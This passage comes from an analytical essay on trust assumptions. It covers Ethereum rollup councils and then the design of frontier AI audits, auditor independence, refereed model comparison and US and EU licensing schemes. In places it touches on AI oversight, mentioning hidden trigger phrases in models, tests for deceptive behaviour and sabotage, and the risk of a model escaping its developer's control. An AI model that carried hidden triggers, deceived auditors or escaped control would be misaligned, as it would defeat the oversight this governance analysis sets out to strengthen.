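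Advance notice gives projects time to improve. L2BEAT allowed six months before enforcing the 2025 principle, and six of the eight projects that Bankless listed at Stage 1 had recently upgraded to meet it. But the delay also meant that OP Mainnet could keep its grade for months after L2BEAT had published instructions for stealing from it. A rating body can limit this problem by showing the pending downgrade beside the grade from the first day of the six months.

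### Should code or a council have the last word?

Stage 2 is meant to remove people from the system as far as possible. In the Trustless Manifesto of November 2025, Buterin, Yoav Weiss and Marissa Posner made the case for this more broadly. According to Blockworks, they urged developers to rely on mathematics and consensus instead of people or platforms, and argued that Ethereum's success had also made it fragile. On this view, a council is at best temporary. *Ethereum Settlement Score (ESS)*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says developers regarded some of these safeguards as "training wheels" to remove once the system matured.

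The best argument for keeping a council is that code has bugs. In February 2026, after a report from a bug hunter, Scroll's council installed an emergency fix for a missing check that could have stopped the rollup from confirming its records (Scroll Security Council, *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2026-02-23*, 2026). ZKsync also had to replace a faulty verifier. ZK Nation thanks its council, among others, for the quick response in its *Incident Report*, which records no losses. Both bugs involved the same cryptographic operation, ecPairing, which is consistent with Knight and Leveson's suggestion that separate teams make mistakes in the same difficult places.

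Opening a system to everyone can make a bug more dangerous. A flaw that Scroll repaired in November 2026 could have let an attacker reuse a valid proof to approve false balances. Only Scroll's appointed prover could have exploited it, unless the rollup had entered an emergency mode that opens after seven days without a confirmed report. EconoTimes reported that this mode never opened. The mode protects users if their operator disappears, as the walkaway test is meant to encourage, but here it would have removed the last barrier to theft.

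Users may have to protect their own money when a system has no council. Abrams (2026) reported on 6 December, in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, that today's computers could attack a cryptographic system used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash. Nobody can alter Tornado Cash's core contracts, and the Ethereum Foundation urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money.

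Stage 2 lets a council act immediately only on bugs that the chain can detect, such as when two contradictory proofs both pass as valid. This removes most of the council's power to steal. But it would also prevent a council from quietly installing a fix for a privately reported bug, as Scroll's council did in February. Users would have to wait 30 days for that fix unless someone first demonstrated the bug on the chain.

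Buterin, although a co-author of the manifesto, is wary of moving to Stage 2 too early. In ChainCatcher's version of his post on the stages, he says the worst choice is Stage 2 with a Stage 0-quality proof system. He would like L2BEAT to show audits of proof systems alongside the stages. L2BEAT agrees that its stages measure decentralisation, not security, and that a team could easily launch a "very unsafe but Stage 2 project". It is researching a separate rating for the risk of bugs, but has not yet found a way to review the audits of so many projects.

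Until such a rating exists, the walkaway test looks like the better next step for most rollups. It would meet the manifesto's demand that users not depend on a council for ordinary withdrawals, while still letting the council repair faulty code. But Scroll's emergency mode suggests that someone should check the backup route for bugs as carefully as the main one.

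## Grading an audit of an AI developer

OP Mainnet's rules are public code, so L2BEAT could show that the rollup deserved a lower grade. An AI developer keeps most of its models, test results and internal decisions private. Outsiders who want to know whether it handles a dangerous model properly have to rely on an auditor, who in turn depends on other people.

Suppose a new model can help amateurs break into computer networks, and the harm to prevent is a release with this problem unfixed. An audit prevents it only if four parties do their jobs:

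- The developer's staff give the auditor the right model and accurate records.
- The auditor looks hard enough to find the problem, and reports it.
- Whoever controls the report lets other people see it.
- Whoever can delay the release, such as a board or a regulator, acts on the report.

The audit fails if any of the four fails, so it requires all four to be honest (4-of-4, the N-of-N grade). If each fails independently 10% of the time, the audit fails 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% of the time.

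One company often fills three of these roles. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside assessors usually work under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Where no regulator can step in, the developer also decides whether to act on the results. L2BEAT counts all the keys held by one organisation as one. By that rule, there would be two parties here, the company and the auditor, and both have to be honest.

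With the same figures, the audit now fails only 19% of the time, because the company's failures all happen together. But the audit always fails when the company is dishonest, so the lower rate offers little reassurance to someone who suspects the company. Such an audit can catch mistakes that the company would want to fix, but it offers almost no protection if the company lies.

A well-meaning auditor may still not be honest in Felten's sense, which includes being able to do the job. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate needs. An auditor with complete access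 but only four days to use it may still miss a problem.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Several coauthors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in audits spreading. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates loose and very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels depended on large investments starting soon.

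| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Outputs of several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and a little private information | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of past incidents, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
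| AAL-3 | Several years | Everything inside every model, the training data, and internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of sites and hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and obvious mismatches between a company's policies and its paperwork. They accept most of the company's statements without checking them, so they would miss an undisclosed model or anything else the company hid. They would also miss abilities that take skill to bring out. The finding is sound only if the company and the auditor are both honest, which is a 2-of-2 trust assumption.

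At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examine is the one customers use. This can expose negligence, cherry-picked results and rules that nobody follows. But the auditors still assume that their samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them, so a secret training run could escape notice.

In M-of-N terms the grade is still 2-of-2, but the audit requires less honesty from the company. An AAL-2 audit can work even if the company is careless or incompetent, as long as it means well. The notation doesn't show this improvement, which is probably the most valuable one available soon.

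At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues explicitly assume that the monitoring works as intended and that "at least one auditor is honest and competent". The second condition is a 1-of-N assumption about the auditors. At this level, auditors can detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. They could still miss a sophisticated deception that compromised the monitoring itself, or one in which several parties colluded.

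The 1-of-N grade holds only where the auditors examine the same things. AAL-3 allows a lead auditor to hire specialist teams, and a biologist, a network security expert and a governance lawyer might each examine a different part of the company. If the biologist misses a problem, neither of the others will find it, so the audit as a whole is 3-of-3. A lead auditor who collects all the findings could also leave one out, although AAL-3 partly guards against this because an oversight body receives the unredacted reports.

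AAL-4 is meant to work even against a company that has large resources and cheats whenever it can. Independently selected teams with "no shared dependencies" verify the results, destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering, and try to defeat the verification tools. The audit no longer depends on the company's honesty, and one honest team should be enough. It could still fail because of a new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. The proposal is inconsistent about the number of auditors. Its summary calls for multiple teams, but its fuller description allows "one or more" lead auditors, and a single lead who controlled the findings would be a 1-of-1 dependency.

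All four levels describe confidence in the auditors' conclusion. They do not measure whether a regulator or board will act on it, and even an AAL-4 report cannot prevent harm if nobody does.

By January 2026, companies had piloted only AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues place one assessment by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, at this level. METR saw an unredacted safety document and could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Separately, METR reviewed Anthropic's methods and evidence for a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK's institute had also assessed 30 models in about two years.

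AAL-2 was supposed to become feasible around the middle of 2026. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google funded, wrote that developers still restricted access for security reasons and that evaluators lacked the information they needed. They proposed common access tiers and security controls, which AAL-2 audits would need. This suggests that deeper audits had not become routine, but most of their evidence came from workshops in late 2025, so we can learn little from it about any pilots that began in 2026.

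### One auditor or three

Adding auditors is the obvious way to move an audit up the scale, but how much it helps depends on what the auditors have in common and who controls their reports.

The chance that the public never learns that the model helps amateurs break into networks depends on how often each step of the audit fails. For illustration, suppose the evidence an auditor receives is false or incomplete 10% of the time, an auditor with good evidence misses or hides the problem 10% of the time, and a company that can withhold a damaging report does so 10% of the time.

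With one auditor and a company that controls publication, all three steps have to go right for the problem to become public, so it stays hidden in 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of cases.

Suppose three auditors each have separate access to the evidence and the right to publish. Each fails in 1 − 0.9² = 19% of cases. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.19³, or about 0.7%.

In the last arrangement, three auditors can publish but all of them work from the same logs, which the company supplies. If the logs are false, all three fail. If the logs are sound, all three fail only once in a thousand times. The total is

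0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1³ = 10.1%.

| Arrangement | Who must be honest for the public to hear | Chance the problem stays hidden | Chance nobody acts on it, if a regulator also fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor, company controls the report | The suppliers of the evidence, the auditor and whoever releases the report | 27.1% | 34.4% |
| Three auditors with separate access and the right to publish | One auditor, with sound evidence | 0.7% | 10.6% |
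| Three auditors with the right to publish, all using the company's logs | Whoever supplies the logs, and one auditor | 10.1% | 19.1% |

A hundred auditors reading the same logs would still leave the risk at 10%. A single auditor with the right to publish would leave it at 19%, so adding the second and third auditors in the last row removes less than half of that risk. The money would be better spent on checking where the logs come from.

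Separate access is hard to arrange because nearly everything an auditor sees comes through the company's own systems. Three auditors may each choose their own tests but run them all through one interface built by the company. A false display could then fool all three, as one fooled the signers at Bybit. Auditors can reduce this dependence by choosing whom to interview, comparing the private model with the public one, and giving employees a protected way to report missing records. Fully separate evidence probably requires the hardware checks of AAL-4.

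The right to publish matters even more than the table suggests. Suppose the company hires three auditors in secret, gives them all good evidence and publishes only the most favourable report. It can then mislead the public if any one of them misses the problem. The chance of that is 27.1%, compared with 10% for a single auditor. If all three reports were published, only one auditor would need to catch the problem (1-of-3), but now all three must (3-of-3), so each extra auditor increases the risk. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes do not even disclose who their evaluators are. A public register of audits, with a due date for each report, would at least make a missing report visible.

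Adding auditors also adds risks that the table leaves out. Keeping the company's secrets requires every auditor to be honest. If each has a 1% chance of leaking something valuable, the chance that at least one of three auditors does so is about 3%. The danger grows as auditors get deeper access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator could misuse a version of the model that never refuses requests, or work out details of the model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words.

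A common way to limit leaks is to split the work so that no auditor sees everything. Brundage and colleagues list this among the methods that other industries use. But splitting the work removes the overlap that makes one honest auditor enough. A developer could instead let two auditors examine the most dangerous abilities in full and divide the less critical work among specialists.

Adding auditors also raises the chance of a false alarm. If three auditors each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a serious problem, about 14% of safe models will face at least one false alarm. Someone then has to decide which auditor is right.

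### Who pays the auditor

The 10% failure rate for auditors was a guess, and real auditors can fail much more often when the companies they inspect pay them. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain factories there had to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years with the regulator's help. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups and left one under the old rules. For the other group, they changed several things together:

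- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers went back to a random selection of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion.

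The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so at least part of the difference came from the rules rather than the choice of auditors.

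These results matter for AI audits in which the developer pays the auditor. If 59% of plants broke the limit and auditors reported that 7% did, they passed at least 88% of the plants that broke it. Three AI auditors who each missed violations at that rate would all miss the same violation 68% of the time (0.88³), even if their failures were independent. They probably would not be independent, because all three would have the same reason to please the developer that pays them, even if they shared no staff, software or evidence.

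AI evaluators face a similar pressure even when their fee doesn't depend on what they find. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators, who depend on developers for access to future models, may soften criticism to keep it. A developer that can choose among approved verifiers has the same kind of influence. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit, and audit firms to avoid relying on one client for a large part of their income. Other professions often treat 10% or 15% of annual fees from one client as the warning level, which may be too strict for a field with so few potential clients.

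Their paper also lists other sources of money, including insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator. It does not choose among them, because evidence is scarce, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate risk estimates, but only for losses they would have to cover. A levy would be closer to the Gujarat system if developers could not choose the auditor or decide who received the next contract.

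Repeat checks may be harder to apply to AI developers. An engineer can measure the same chimney again a week later. A second evaluator can rerun a test of hacking ability on a saved copy of a model, but cannot so easily repeat a judgement about whether managers take safety seriously. The field is also small, with perhaps a few hundred full-time specialists in January 2026, fewer than 25 of them at Apollo Research, so whoever checks an audit might well be a former colleague of the auditor.

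Plants in the reformed group got random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. A regulator that copied only the payment rule might get much less benefit. A sensible start would be to apply all three changes to tests that someone can repeat, and to publish how often the second result differs from the first.

### Choosing between two models with one test

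Another way to get one honest party is to give two experts opposite interests. *Refereed Learning*, by Canetti and colleagues, shows how much a checker with few resources could then learn about two models it cannot see inside.

The checker wants to know which of two models makes fewer errors. Finding the true answer for any input takes a lot of resources, perhaps because it requires a laboratory experiment. Two "provers" have far more computing power than the checker and can run such experiments. One prover is honest and the other may lie, but the checker does not know which one is honest.

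For models that are simply right or wrong on each input, the method picks one whose error rate is at most (1 + ε) times that of the better model. With ε = 0.1, if the better model errs once in a million inputs, the chosen one errs at most 1.1 times in a million. The checker can make both ε and the chance of a wrong choice as small as it likes, though a smaller ε requires more communication. It looks up the true answer only once. When some errors are worse than others, the method guarantees only that the chosen model's average loss is at most (3 + ε) times that of the better model.

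The method works because only the inputs on which the models disagree can show which is better. If one model errs once in a million inputs and the other twice, random testing could take a million tests to find one such input. If the models give yes-or-no answers and never err on the same input, the worse model is wrong on two out of three of the inputs where they disagree. A sample of 51 of these inputs would then identify the better model about 99% of the time.

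The checker still has to find those inputs without doing the search itself. For example, the models might disagree on inputs 2, 3 and 7 out of eight. A lying prover claims four disagreements, two among inputs 1–4 and two among inputs 5–8. The honest prover points to the second half, which contains only one. The liar then has to split its false count, and claims one disagreement in 5–6 and one in 7–8. The honest prover points to 5–6, and the liar has to name an input there, say 5. The checker runs both models on input 5, sees that they agree, and knows which prover lied.

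Rollup disputes are settled by the same narrowing, applied to a computation instead of a count. Once the checker has a reliable count, it can draw disagreements at random. For example, it might ask for the second disagreement and be told "input 3". It would then confirm that the models disagree on that input and use the same narrowing procedure to check that exactly one disagreement comes earlier.

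The checker then asks both provers for the true answer on each input in its sample. As long as they agree, it can believe them, since one of them is honest. The first time they differ, it runs the experiment itself and from then on relies only on the prover that told the truth. If both provers tell the same lie, the checker never runs the experiment and may choose the worse model. The method therefore rests on a 1-of-2 honesty assumption, and its provers need to be as independent as any pair of auditors. Canetti and colleagues think the guarantee often survives even if neither prover is honest by nature, as long as each wants the other to lose.

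The checker must also be able to choose its one test. If it only receives random examples with their true answers, a lying prover can claim that the worse model is perfect until one of the examples contradicts the claim. For a difference of one in a million, this could again take around a million examples. The same holds for an auditor who can look only at the cases the company sends.

### What the provers have to do

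The checker does less work because the provers do more. If an input consists of d binary digits, there are 2ᵈ possible inputs, and provers with no prior knowledge of the models may have to try a large share of these inputs. Thirty digits give about a billion inputs. A request of a hundred letters takes up several hundred digits, which gives more possible inputs than any computer could try.

No method can avoid this if provers can only run the models and see their outputs. For example, two models might each output 1 on a different secret input and 0 everywhere else, with one of them matching the truth exactly. The models look identical until somebody tries one of the two secret inputs. Auditors would face much the same difficulty with an AI model that has a hidden trigger phrase.

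Canetti and colleagues show that reading the models' code does not in general solve the problem, by connecting the task to a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition offers three options, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and at least one must hold. The question is whether any choice of values satisfies the whole list.

Given a 3-SAT puzzle, we can build two models. The first outputs 1 when its input solves the puzzle with the first variable true, and the second does the same with the first variable false. We secretly pick one model as the truth and ask the checker and provers which is better. If the puzzle has a solution, the models differ and only the one we picked is free of errors, so the checker and provers must name it at least two-thirds of the time. If it has no solution, both models always output 0, and the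 checker and provers can only guess. Repeating the test with fresh picks therefore reveals whether the puzzle has a solution, so the checker and provers together cannot be much faster than the best method for 3-SAT.

When Canetti and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, researchers generally assumed that 3-SAT was exponentially hard. The Exponential Time Hypothesis put this precisely: for some fixed c above zero, every method needs time of at least 2ᶜⁿ for n variables. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the time its algorithm needs, apart from a much smaller factor, as 2 raised to a power of order

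n × log log n / √(log n).

This power grows with n, but its ratio to n shrinks toward zero, so it eventually falls below cn for any fixed positive c. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) separately refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input.

The link between model comparison and 3-SAT still holds, because it never depended on the hypothesis. But it no longer implies that provers who can read the code need exponential time. They may need only as much time as the new algorithms take. For models that are themselves 3-SAT formulas, provers probably do need less than exponential time, because the new algorithms also count solutions, and counting is most of the provers' work.

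A weaker barrier remains because 3-SAT is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for it, meaning one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, would give fast algorithms for a huge class of other problems. The new algorithms are nowhere near that fast. Provers who could compare any two models quickly would therefore still achieve something that most researchers consider impossible. The result for provers who cannot see inside the models is also unaffected, since it assumes nothing about 3-SAT.

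The refutation makes no practical difference to an auditor today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

Some comparisons take little computation anyway. For example, if each model depends on only ten known yes-or-no facts about an applicant, the provers need to try at most 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million.

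For larger models, a checker can allow a small fixed error in addition to the percentage error. If the fixed error is one in a thousand and ε = 0.1, then, ignoring constant factors, the provers run about 100,000 random inputs through both models and find the true answer for about 100 of them. The checker still runs at most one test. An audit could use this to settle whether a developer's new filter for dangerous chemistry questions is better than the old one. The developer and a critic would be the two provers, and a panel of chemists would supply the true answers.

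But the cheaper version would usually miss rare failures. If the new filter let through one dangerous request in a million, a sample of 100,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including one. Many audit questions, such as whether a company would delay a profitable release, also have no true answer that a panel could look up.

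## Grading a licensing body or a market of approved verifiers

An auditor can report a dangerous model but usually can't stop its release. Lawmakers in the US and Europe have been deciding who should have that power. They could give it to one regulator, or require several agencies to agree. They could also license private verifiers and either let the developer pick one or assign one at random.

All of these designs can fail on safety, by approving a dangerous model, or on liveness, by refusing a safe and useful one.

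Suppose five bodies can do the job. Each has a 10% chance of being lax, meaning it would approve a dangerous model, and a 5% chance of refusing a safe one. Suppose also, for now, that they fail independently.

If all five verifiers must approve a model, a dangerous one gets through only when all five are lax, which has a chance of 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. But at least one verifier will refuse a safe model 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6% of the time. If the developer may instead choose its verifier, and can find out which are lax, a dangerous model can get through when at least one is lax, which has a chance of 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

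| Design | Who must be honest to stop a dangerous model | Wrongful approval | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator | The regulator (1-of-1) | 10% | 5% |
| Five agencies, all of which must approve | Any one agency (1-of-5) | 0.001% | 22.6% |
| Five verifiers, developer chooses | All five verifiers (5-of-5) | 41% | 0.00003% |
| Five verifiers, random assignment | Whichever verifier the draw picks (1-of-1) | 10% | 5% |

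Letting the developer choose its verifier becomes riskier with each new licence. With ten verifiers, the chance that at least one is lax is 65%, but the developer still has to find a lax one. A developer that chooses blindly succeeds only 10% of the time, and one that can try two verifiers before anybody notices succeeds 19% of the time.

Random assignment and a single regulator have the same figures for one model, but not for a series of them. Suppose developers submit ten dangerous models over several years, and a lax body stays lax. A single regulator has a 10% chance of approving all ten and otherwise approves none. With five verifiers and a new draw for each model, the chance that at least one model gets through is about 37%. The average number of wrongful approvals is the same, so random assignment suits harms that add up gradually, such as the factory pollution in Gujarat. If one release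 could be catastrophic, the single regulator is safer on these figures.

Requiring approval from any three of the five keeps both error rates low, with wrongful approval at 0.9% and wrongful refusal at 0.1%. But every model then needs at least three full evaluations, and the field has only a few hundred specialists.

### Pressure on all five agencies

The 0.001% figure holds only if nothing can make all five agencies lax at once. But agencies of the same government may get their money from one ministry, and a president who wants a domestic company to beat a foreign rival can pressure all of them at the same time. If there is a 5% chance of such pressure, and each agency is still lax 10% of the time overall, the common-cause formula gives about a 5% chance of a wrongful approval, which is 5,000 times the original figure. Safe models would still need approval from all five agencies, so the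 public would pay for five reviews and get little more protection than from one.

The pressure can also come from industry. Regulatory capture is the tendency of regulators to end up serving the companies they are supposed to control, and it doesn't require bribery. Large US banks have long had government examiners working on their premises. A 2009 review led by the finance professor David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that examiners had become too deferential to the banks.

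Companies can also influence the rules before a regulator exists. In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it had been showing lawmakers a draft AI safety bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

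Anthropic called these "sensible policies" that it had advocated openly since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Whatever Anthropic's motives, a law that makes it too hard to block a model restrains every agency equally, however independent, so adding agencies would not help. Separate agencies are otherwise worth having mainly when different people control their budgets and can dismiss their heads.

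### How manufacturers choose their approvers in the EU

The European Union has decades of experience with approvers that companies choose. Before a manufacturer can sell a high-risk medical device there, a "notified body" has to certify it. Notified bodies are mostly private organisations that national governments have authorised. The manufacturer picks one from any member country and pays it, and one certificate lets the manufacturer sell the device throughout the EU. In 2012 there were about 80 notified bodies. If each had an independent 10% chance of being lax, the chance that at least one was lax would have been 99.98%.

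That year, reporters from the medical journal *BMJ* and the British newspaper the *Daily Telegraph* went looking for one. They invented a manufacturer and a metal-on-metal hip implant modelled on a type that had already harmed patients. Their paperwork contained signs that the implant could release toxic amounts of metal into the body. Staff at some notified bodies still indicated they were willing to certify it.

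The investigation shows that a manufacturer with a bad product could find an approver willing to take it on, as the 41% calculation assumes. The fake hip never received a certificate, though, so it might have failed a later check.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Its notified body, the large German organisation TÜV Rheinland, visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected the company's business records or tested the implants. TÜV Rheinland has always maintained that PIP deceived it too.

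In March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures, the French regulator inspected the factory and uncovered the fraud. By then, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A review for the British government later found the implants two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other brands.

Patients depended on PIP to be honest and on TÜV Rheinland to look beyond what PIP showed it. Both assumptions failed, whether or not PIP chose TÜV Rheinland for being lenient. Assigning verifiers at random would not have helped if every notified body had announced its visits and not checked the accounts. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

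The EU tightened its supervision of notified bodies in 2013 and adopted a new law in 2017, which took effect in 2021. The law requires notified bodies to inspect factories without warning at least once every five years. A manufacturer may apply to only one body at a time for the same assessment and must disclose any earlier refusal. If the manufacturer withdraws an application before the decision, that body must tell the other notified bodies.

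These rules make it hard to find a lax body by trial and error. They are less effective against a manufacturer that already knows which body is lax, because it can go there first and never be refused. The manufacturer also still pays the body it chooses.

The stricter regime made approvals slower. Only about 20 notified bodies had qualified when the new law took effect, and manufacturers waited a long time for certificates. In 2023, the EU postponed the deadlines for existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, partly to avoid shortages in hospitals. Governments should expect the same problem with AI if they require approval from a small number of qualified verifiers.

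### Who could approve or block an AI model

Several American states have considered markets of this kind for AI. California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the bill, as described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, a state agency would designate auditors with demonstrated expertise as "independent verification organizations" to check AI systems against state law or an advanced safety standard. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would create a licence for such organisations, as would a Minnesota bill listed in LegiPlex's *Minnesota House Bill HF4544* (2026). The Virginia General Assembly asked for a study first, due on 1 November 2026.

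*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, describes the state schemes as markets that companies can opt into. In a voluntary scheme, a developer that is refused a certificate can still put its model on the market. If states accepted one another's licences, they would also recreate the European problem. Four states with five verifiers each would give developers a choice of 20, and the chance that at least one was lax would be 88%.

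The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department but could choose which one.

The July text has protections that the EU lacked in PIP's time. The developer must give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier reports at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold the report. If the models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, the verifier loses its licence, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. A lax verifier therefore risks all its future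 income. This threat works only if officials discover the laxness, which they might not do until a disaster.

The verifier can't block a release. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the July version of the bill "still a visibility bill at heart", though one with strong enforcement powers. The Secretary of Commerce holds those powers and could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The government would intervene when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

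Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, and two rival proposals have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills as they stood on 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

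| Law or proposal | Who tests the model | Whose approval a release needs | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | A licensed verifier that the developer chooses | Nobody's | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The new regulator's | The new regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | No separate approval, but the model must meet federal standards | The Secretary of Commerce |
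| EU AI Act (in force) | The European Commission or experts it appoints, if it decides to investigate | Nobody's | The European Commission |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer determined to release a dangerous model is stopped only if the verifier spots the danger and the Secretary then acts. If each independently fails 10% of the time, the model is released 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. If the developer can try five verifiers and needs only one to miss the danger, the model is released 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47% of the time.

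Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act blocks a model's release when the regulator does nothing. Suppose the regulator relies entirely on the verifier's findings, and its 10% failure rate comes from being too slow or short of staff to decide. A dangerous model is then released only if the verifier misses the danger and the regulator is working normally, which happens 9% of the time. But one safe model in ten is also blocked. If the regulator instead fails because it is captured and approves everything, dangerous models are released 19% of the time, the same as under the FRONTIER Act.

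Under the SAFE AI Act, one department would set the standards, test the models and decide whether to block them. If these functions always fail together, and do so 10% of the time, a dangerous model gets out only 10% of the time, because there is no separate verifier that could also fail. Felten gives this reason for assigning several jobs to a group that users already rely on. But capturing the department would defeat every check at once, and evaluators who work inside a company every day may become as deferential as the bank examiners. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three bills, but point out that most of its measures would not begin for 18 months.

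For now, developers still choose who audits them. The SI Force, a White House task force on AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

These figures apply only to models the law covers. The July text defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The official in charge may raise this threshold but not lower it. If better methods let developers build dangerous models below the threshold, no verifier would have to examine them.

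The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model's source code and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists may alert it to a danger, but only the Commission can enforce these rules, so enforcement depends on a single body, as in the example of the ten reviewers and one official.

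### Enforcers and appeals

Spreading enforcement among several authorities could reduce that dependence. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) made this argument for a June forerunner of the FRONTIER Act. The forerunner let state attorneys general enforce the rules so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". Enforcement would then need only one willing state out of fifty.

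The July text weakens this. A state can sue a developer for breaking the reporting and audit rules, but once the US Attorney General sues over the same violation, no state may start a new case and any existing state case must pause. An Attorney General who wanted to protect a company could therefore file a weak case and hold up all fifty states. A time limit on the pause, or a right for states to continue if the federal case stalls, would fix this.

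The revised bill and its two rivals all leave stronger state laws in place, which the July version did not fully do. State regulators do not depend on the president for their jobs, so they are a better backup against political pressure than another office in the Commerce Department.

Appeals also affect the two kinds of error differently. A developer can generally ask a US federal court to review an agency's final order, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the Commission's fines. The people a dangerous model might harm rarely know enough to challenge its approval, and may have no right to do so. Suppose courts overturn half of all wrongful refusals and, by mistake, 5% of rightful ones. The single regulator's wrongful refusals then fall from 5% to 2.5%, while its wrongful approvals rise from 10% to 14.5%. The right to appeal is still worth having, since an agency could otherwise ruin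 a company without giving reasons. A law could restore some balance by letting a state or a public advocate appeal approvals.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose another remedy for lax verifiers, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a verifier's accreditation. The government would have final approval of its standards. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms that would stop AI companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

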